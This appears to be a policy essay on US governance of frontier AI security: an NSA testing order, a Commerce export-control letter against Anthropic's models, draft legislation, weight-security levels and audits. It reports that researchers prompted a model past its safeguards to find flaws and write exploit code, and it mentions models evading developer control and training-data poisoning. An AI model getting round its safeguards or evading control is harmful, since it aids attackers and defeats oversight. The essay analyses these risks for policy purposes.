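Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives a decision about model capabilities to the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, requires several departments to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. The director determines which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials. The order does not cover biological weapons or AI research.

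A developer may then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The security conditions in this part of the order apply to the government's access to the model and set no standard for the developer's own servers. The order creates no right enforceable in court, so a company that disagreed with its designation could not sue under it.

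The White House finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that officials discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. Semafor's columnist thinks the secrecy hides little because safety testing is still immature, and says the process is really useful for giving the government a head start on what is coming, including for offensive hacking.

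That second purpose is a problem if the NSA also sets security levels. The agency's knowledge of foreign spies would help it choose a level, but it also conducts hacking operations and may want early access to a model for its own use. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports a warning from Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that government involvement in choosing partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. A secret threshold makes this hard to detect because outsiders can't compare two companies' results.

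### The export-control letter

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic by a different route. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for selected security partners. On 12 June a letter from the department suspended access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

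Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a report of this bypass led to the letter. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass gave users a working "cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that every other model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If that is right, the government restricted an ability that was already public, though Anthropic ran the comparison itself.

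The government later confirmed the main facts. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was "based on our evaluation of the risks". He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does such assessments, and that no other department had to agree to the letter. He would not say whether a reported call from Amazon's chief executive had influenced the decision.

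Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs an export licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. Commerce has regularly sent such letters about chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The letter's legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule on military intelligence users from a few countries, yet covered all foreigners. Using Fable may also not count as an export, because customers receive only answers, never the weights or code. One company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June.

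White House officials at first wanted Anthropic to guarantee that nobody could bypass the guardrails on any of its frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Two weeks of negotiation followed. Commerce let roughly 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

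By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. In a letter that Reuters saw, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. He added that he could reimpose the restrictions (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

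The department acted three days after the release, far faster than it could have written a regulation. But the letter did not explain the concern in any detail, and the government had published no test for Anthropic to meet. Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Some observers suspected a grudge because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and the government had no published criteria to cite in response.

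The letter also did little to secure the weights, which stayed on the same servers. Rozenshtein argues that export law fits weights better than it fits customers' use of a model, but a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers needed to fix the faults. RAND's SL3 benchmark limits how many people have access to the weights, whatever their nationality.

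The NSA's voluntary process looks less voluntary after the letter. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the executive order.

### A registered evaluator and a federal judge

Anthropic responded with a draft bill that would make a repeat much harder. Politico first reported the draft on 16 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each developer and its models. The evaluators would have 72 hours to report any "imminent enumerated risk" they found.

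Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend it. The judge would need to find a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

This procedure is appealing after June because the government would have to present its evidence to someone who works for neither the White House nor the company, and the company could respond. But it would be a poor way to assign security levels, because poorly guarded weights rarely create an imminent risk. By the time the risk was imminent, the weights might well have been stolen. The reported remedy, suspension, would also leave the weights stored where they were.

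The draft does include a separate security duty. A spokesperson said that developers must "maintain a robust security programme", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The June proposal behind the bill, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asks developers to protect their whole development environment against insiders and outsiders and to share details with an agency on request. It lists state actors among the attackers but does not specify a level of protection. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the June proposal covered a developer only if it built very large models and also had either AI revenue above $500 million a year or research spending above $1 billion, so a small biology laboratory would fall outside it.

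Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. This would remove the most direct pressure, but an evaluator whose finding is expensive for the developer may still lose the next contract, so a law could let the agency assign evaluators to companies and rotate them. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill, would have GAO report each year on whether auditors remain independent of the companies they audit. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the act would also let the government halt dangerous deployments. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

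Judges are probably more useful for reviewing the choice of level than for making it first. They have little basis for deciding whether 12 successful break-ins out of 20 show that a model is dangerous, but they are used to asking whether an agency followed its own published test, gave reasons and treated rival companies alike.

Intelligence agencies could therefore advise on which attackers want a given ability, while a civilian agency publishes the table of tiers and places each model in it, using evidence from evaluators inside the company. This division of work would fit the hazard levels in the November policy framework. It depends on the civilian agency having enough good testers, and CAISI would have to do much more than it does now.

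### When a developer disputes its tier

Whoever decides, some developers will object, and the law must fix which level applies in the meantime. If the lower one does, a company can delay the security simply by appealing. The earlier decision rule, with the same invented numbers, suggests how much the delay could cost. If the higher level's cut in the risk of theft is spread evenly over two years, an appeal of three months covers an eighth of that period, and the expected loss is

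p × (q / 8) × L = 0.2 × (0.1 / 8) × $100 billion = $250 million

The higher level should hold during the appeal if three months of it would cost less than that. It often will if the developer has already installed the equipment. If not, the rule effectively halts training, and three months of lost training at a leading company could cost more than $250 million. A compromise would move the disputed checkpoint to an isolated network and let the developer keep training its other models.

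The agency needs a deadline too. Under Gottheimer's bill, a developer may go ahead if the NSA misses its deadline, which gives the agency a reason to decide on time. For weights, a safer rule would keep the higher level in force after a missed deadline but let the developer go straight to a judge.

The burden of proof matters most when the tests are inconclusive. Article 52 puts it on the developer once a model meets the compute threshold, while Anthropic's draft puts it on the government. For security levels, the developer is better placed to bear it, because it has the model and the records and can run more tests. But the developer needs a standard it can meet. The guarantee that White House officials first demanded from Anthropic would have kept the models off the market indefinitely, however safe they were. An agency could instead specify in advance which tests the developer must run,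 with what tools and token budget, and how far below the threshold the score must fall. If the developer met that standard, the agency would need its own evidence to keep the model in the higher tier.

Moving a model down a tier needs its own procedure, and Moran's bill doesn't have one. The EU's six-month wait is too long for AI, since an open model may match a closed one's cyber ability in that time. A developer should be able to apply for a lower tier as soon as someone publishes a model with the same dangerous ability.

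Tiers could also expire after, say, six months unless the agency renews them. That would spare companies the years it took to correct tiers under CFATS, but an agency short of staff might let a dangerous model's tier expire by accident. If the law set SL3 as a fixed minimum, the model would then drop only to SL3.

A developer may also ask for a lower level because it has trained a dangerous ability out of its model. Even if a thief could not restore the ability with extra training, only the new version could move to the lower level. The older checkpoints still have the ability, so the developer would have to delete them or keep them at the higher level.

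## Can a required level be reached and checked?

Placing a model in a tier that requires SL4 achieves little if the developer cannot reach SL4, or if an inspector cannot tell SL4 from SL2. Levels are harder to reach and to check towards the top of RAND's scale.

### The levels developers reach today

AI developers do not announce which of RAND's levels they have reached, so the available estimates come from outsiders. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might be starting on parts of SL4 and that some were much lower. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which RAND's SL2 benchmark forbids.

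This was one person's informal judgment in May 2025, and her task force exists to promote stronger security. Anthropic has since adopted ASL-3 and OpenAI has tightened its controls for Astra, so the estimate is probably out of date for at least those two companies. RAND's July 2026 study of algorithmic insights suggests only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at its lower levels.

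If Thiergart was right, most developers would not have met a legal requirement for SL3 in 2025, but could have met it in a year or so. A law requiring SL4 would have stopped nearly all of them.

### Stopping a state's top-priority operation

People disagree about whether any company could reach SL5, as RAND's experts already did in 2024. According to SecurityWeek's summary of RAND's study that year, future models that have to interact with the internet will probably be too complex to secure with current methods.

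The sceptics have a strong case. A developer has to decrypt its weights on thousands of chips every day to earn money from them. An attacker has years to prepare and needs to succeed only once, perhaps through a supplier or an employee. A company that finds the full requirements too burdensome may also adopt something weaker and call it SL5.

Thiergart accepts that developers are not protected against such an operation, but she thinks SL5 is possible if they make their systems radically simpler, because complexity gives an attacker more places to enter. She expects this to take a huge construction effort and close cooperation between companies and the government, which she does not think SL4 requires. She also leaves open whether a developer could keep answering customers' queries at SL5.

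Even a defence that eventually fails can be worth building if it greatly increases the resources needed for theft, because a state can run only a few top-priority operations. But if no company can reach SL5, a law that makes it a condition of training amounts to a ban on training models in that tier. Legislators might want such a ban, but they should vote on it explicitly.

### Help that only a government can give

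*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, examines how the US government and developers could strengthen security. It compares American security regimes for chemicals, nuclear power, health records, payment cards and other fields (seven by its own count, although one of its tables lists eight). It also draws on interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, held between January and March 2025. Few interviewees worked at AI companies at the time, and some officials were reluctant to take part because a new administration had just arrived. The study could not determine which kind of regime produces the best security, because there is little public data on how secure the regulated organisations became.

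They describe four options: standards enforced by law, a security authorisation for companies that sell AI to federal agencies, an industry certification scheme, and voluntary cooperation. They expect legal standards to bring the most security and the heaviest burden, and they say the choice depends on how dangerous policymakers think AI could become. Their sketch of the legal option sets tiers by training compute. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would have to defend against state attackers, at roughly SL3 to SL4. Like every compute threshold, these tiers could miss a small but dangerous model.

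Under any of the four options, the government could give developers help they cannot get elsewhere, such as telling them which foreign agencies are trying to steal models. One person from industry complained that the government shares too many technical details, which companies can often find themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives decide how much to spend. Under a law with tiers, such an assessment would also be evidence about whether a model needs SL4.

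Government specialists can also simulate a foreign intelligence agency's attack using classified knowledge of its methods. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, once simulated such an attack on a civilian federal agency for eight months. Mitch and colleagues found that commercial tests usually last two or three months. But the government teams are short of staff, and CISA's shrank in early 2025. Developers may hesitate to let officials into their networks because they fear exposing trade secrets or attracting more scrutiny.

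The third kind of help is checking staff against intelligence records. Only US citizens can get a full security clearance, and Thiergart says a very high proportion of developers' technical staff are not citizens. She also considers the clearance process too slow for the industry. The government could instead investigate foreign employees without granting a clearance, but Mitch and colleagues note that this would need new legal authority. Companies could also submit names and receive only a pass or fail. Chemical plants used to screen workers against the terrorist watch list under the CFATS programme, which identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism.

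A statute that requires SL4 or SL5 should therefore oblige the government to provide these services.

### Why a level defined by its attacker is hard to audit

RAND defines SL4 as protection that can likely stop an OC4 operation, and an auditor would first have to decide what "likely" means. Suppose it means a 90 per cent chance of stopping each attempt. The chance of stopping five independent attempts would then be 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a defence that stops one may well stop a similar one. Still, the leading states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a legal standard would need to specify both a probability and the period it covers.

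Simulated attacks look like the natural test, but it takes many of them to prove much. If an attacker's true chance of success is p, the chance that n independent simulated attacks all fail is (1 − p)^n. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the true chance is below p, an auditor needs

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Three failed attacks show only that the chance of success is below about 63 per cent. The auditor needs 29 failures in a row to show that it is below 10 per cent. If each simulation had the full OC4 budget of $10 million, the series would cost $290 million. If the simulations ran one after another and each lasted eight months, as CISA's exercise did, the series would take 19 years. Nobody could simulate an operation on the scale of OC5.

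A successful simulated attack is much more informative than a failed one, because a single success shows that the developer has fallen short and usually how. Auditors can save time by giving the testers an employee's account and having them try to get the weights out. This tests only the inner defences, but insiders and successful intruders would face those same defences.

Checklists of controls are cheaper, and two auditors using the same one are likely to reach the same answer. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures in RAND's benchmarks for SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of standards and guidance. They found no detailed standard for several important measures, including confidential computing, automated attempts to extract the weights, and SL4's four independent layers of defence. RAND's later list of 262 controls fills part of this gap, but only at SL3. One security expert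 told the researchers that companies can treat such lists as a box-ticking exercise and assume they are secure once they finish.

Companies also tend to overrate their security. The US Defense Department let contractors certify their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found some without multi-factor authentication, a basic protection. Many contractors now need an outside assessment. Outside checks can also fail if the tools are poor. In the payment card industry, some approved scanners missed known flaws, and companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

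Outside experts can instead review the whole system. They read the developer's security plan, interview staff, inspect the site and judge whether the defences together would stop the attacker.

| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Control checklist | Whether each listed measure is in place | The listed measures may not stop the attacker |
| Simulated attack | That a particular route to the weights is open | A few failed attacks prove little, and states have methods the testers lack |
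| Outside review | Whether the defences fit together and suit the threat | Reviewers can disagree, and good ones are scarce |

A shortage of inspectors is less of a problem in AI than elsewhere because there are so few leading developers. The US health department's office for medical privacy at one point had 60 investigators for more than a million organisations. An AI agency with 60 skilled inspectors could station several at each leading company.

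The three methods work best together. A law could define the level by the attacker it must withstand, treat the checklist as a minimum, use simulated attacks to find faults, and leave the final judgment to reviewers who must explain it. A developer that had met every item on the checklist could still fail, so the law would also need to let it challenge the reviewers' reasoning.

### Illinois's annual audits

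Illinois will be the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers, under SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The version of the bill published by the Illinois General Assembly also requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework from that date.

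Law firms disagree about how much the auditor must check. DLA Piper (2026) and Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), read the audit as covering only the law's section on frameworks. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe a wider audit that covers compliance with the whole act and the developer's internal controls. The auditor's report must describe how far the developer complied, explain any deviations and make recommendations.

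McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, describes giving auditors access, under security protocols, to unredacted material that the public cannot see. This would partly answer the complaint that California's law lets companies redact the details of their defences without requiring an audit.

The framework presumably has to cover weight security, since the bill defines model weights and Morrison Foerster says that legislators modelled the bill largely on the California and New York laws. But the developer chooses the level, and the auditor checks whether the developer kept its promises. If the developer promises that staff will log in with hardware keys, the auditor can confirm this quickly. If it promises to stop organised criminals, the auditor has to judge whether its security would do so, which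 is difficult. A cautious developer therefore has a reason to promise specific controls without saying which attackers they would stop.

Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audits may matter more as a source of evidence, because by 2029 they could give Illinois the first independent accounts of whether several large developers protect their weights as they claim.

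### When a company cannot keep its promise

Anthropic has twice made changes to its commitments that it could not have made alone under a statute. In May 2025, it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 must protect against, eight days before announcing that it had activated the standard for Claude Opus 4. The timing suggests that the old wording may have been harder to meet than Anthropic had expected, but doesn't prove it. Protecting weights from insiders is demanding at any company because some staff need access to do their work.

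There is a reasonable argument for Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell short. If a company cannot reach SL5 without government help, promising to pause until it does could mean stopping indefinitely while its rivals continue.

The critics also reasonably argue that a pledge to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing is expensive. Anthropic later delayed a training run, which shows that a company can pause without having promised to, but outsiders can no longer rely on Anthropic to do so.

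### Halt, waiver or grace period

A company can rewrite a policy it cannot meet, but a legislature needs to decide beforehand whether to order a halt, grant a waiver or allow extra time when a developer falls short of its required level.

A halt gives companies the strongest reason to prepare, and it is fair to a developer that could have built SL3 in time but chose not to. If the developer instead lacks a chip that no supplier sells or a background check that only the government can run, a halt is much less fair, and officials would probably relent.

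The law could allow a waiver for such cases. The payment card industry lets a company use a different measure if the company can show that the measure achieves the same security objective. An AI agency could likewise have excused Anthropic from protecting against sophisticated insiders for six months, on condition that only a few named people could reach the weights. The effect on security might have been similar to that of Anthropic's footnote, but the company would have had to persuade the agency, publish the exemption and apply again when it expired.

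Mitch and colleagues found that regulators in other industries usually let companies correct faults before punishing them. Their sketch of an AI law does the same, giving developers 90 days to fix moderate problems and 30 days to fix critical ones. That is enough time to fix a badly configured server, but far too little to move a company from SL2 to SL3, which RAND estimates takes at least six months.

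A longer grace period leaves the weights exposed for longer. In the earlier hypothetical example, a three-month delay had an expected cost of $250 million. A 12-month delay would therefore have an expected cost of about $1 billion, as much as the extra security, unless the developer kept its newest checkpoints on an isolated network.

Fines alone would not make the largest companies comply quickly. In the RAND sketch, penalties for a critical violation start at $10 million and might grow by $5 million a day, with a cap of perhaps 2 per cent of annual revenue. A company with $20 billion in revenue would reach its $400 million cap after 78 days and could then delay without further fines. The sketch therefore also lets the regulator suspend training or deployment.

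### What SL4 and SL5 would cost

Published dollar figures for SL4 or SL5 are hard to find. Mitch and colleagues expect their strictest option to bring steep costs but don't estimate them. The decision rule for assigning tiers depends on the extra cost of the higher level, so it lacks an important input. If that cost were $2 billion instead of the $1 billion in the earlier example, the break-even chance that a model is past the threshold would rise from one in ten to one in five.

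Much of the burden would be lost time. Thiergart warned that dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would make developers prohibitively unproductive, and that few engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20 per cent as much computation as the work it watched, which gives a rough idea of the extra computation needed, though that monitoring was not a full SL4 system. American regulators already estimate the cost of new security rules for chemical and nuclear sites, so Congress could require the same before an agency sets any tier at SL4. Developers would have to supply much of the data, and they would have a reason to exaggerate the costs.

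### What weight protection leaves exposed

Even perfect protection of the weights would not by itself protect algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. RAND's July 2026 study of these insights cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 algorithmic improvements halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief who steals the weights can run one model immediately, but one who steals a better training method can apply it to every later model, given the necessary chips, data and engineers.

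A few cheap techniques for fine-tuning or prompting could let a small team get more out of a model that anyone can download. A terrorist group with such a technique might not need to steal any weights.

Twenty experts contributed to a RAND workshop on these threats in May 2025. The researchers identified 44 ways to steal insights. Most also work against weights, but six are specific to insights, such as drawing information out of staff in conversation, exploiting former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts rated attacks through people as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. A cap on outgoing data is one of the best defences for a file of several terabytes, but it does little to protect an insight that fits in a few lines of code.

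RAND proposes five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five classes of attacker. They supplement the protection of weights, and a company could reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights. The main principle is to divide knowledge so that few people hold all of it. The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice, and ISL3 adds formal classification of information and a programme against insider threats. At ISL4 and ISL5, RAND expects isolated facilities, intensive vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication.

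A law on weights would protect some insights indirectly, because vetted staff and better networks protect both the weights and the insights. Extending the tiers to insights would be much harder to justify and enforce. Inspectors cannot count the people who remember an idea the way they can count copies of a file, and the top levels would restrict what researchers may discuss and where they may go. Legislators could more easily require large developers to classify their most sensitive methods and restrict access to them, which is roughly ISL3.

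Sabotage is another danger. Thiergart argues that a rival state with equally good models would have less reason to steal weights and more reason to damage them, for example by tampering with the training data so that the next model performs worse without the developer noticing. Limits on outgoing data would not stop this, because the attacker is putting data in. A statute that covers only theft would not require developers to check that their weights are still the ones they trained.
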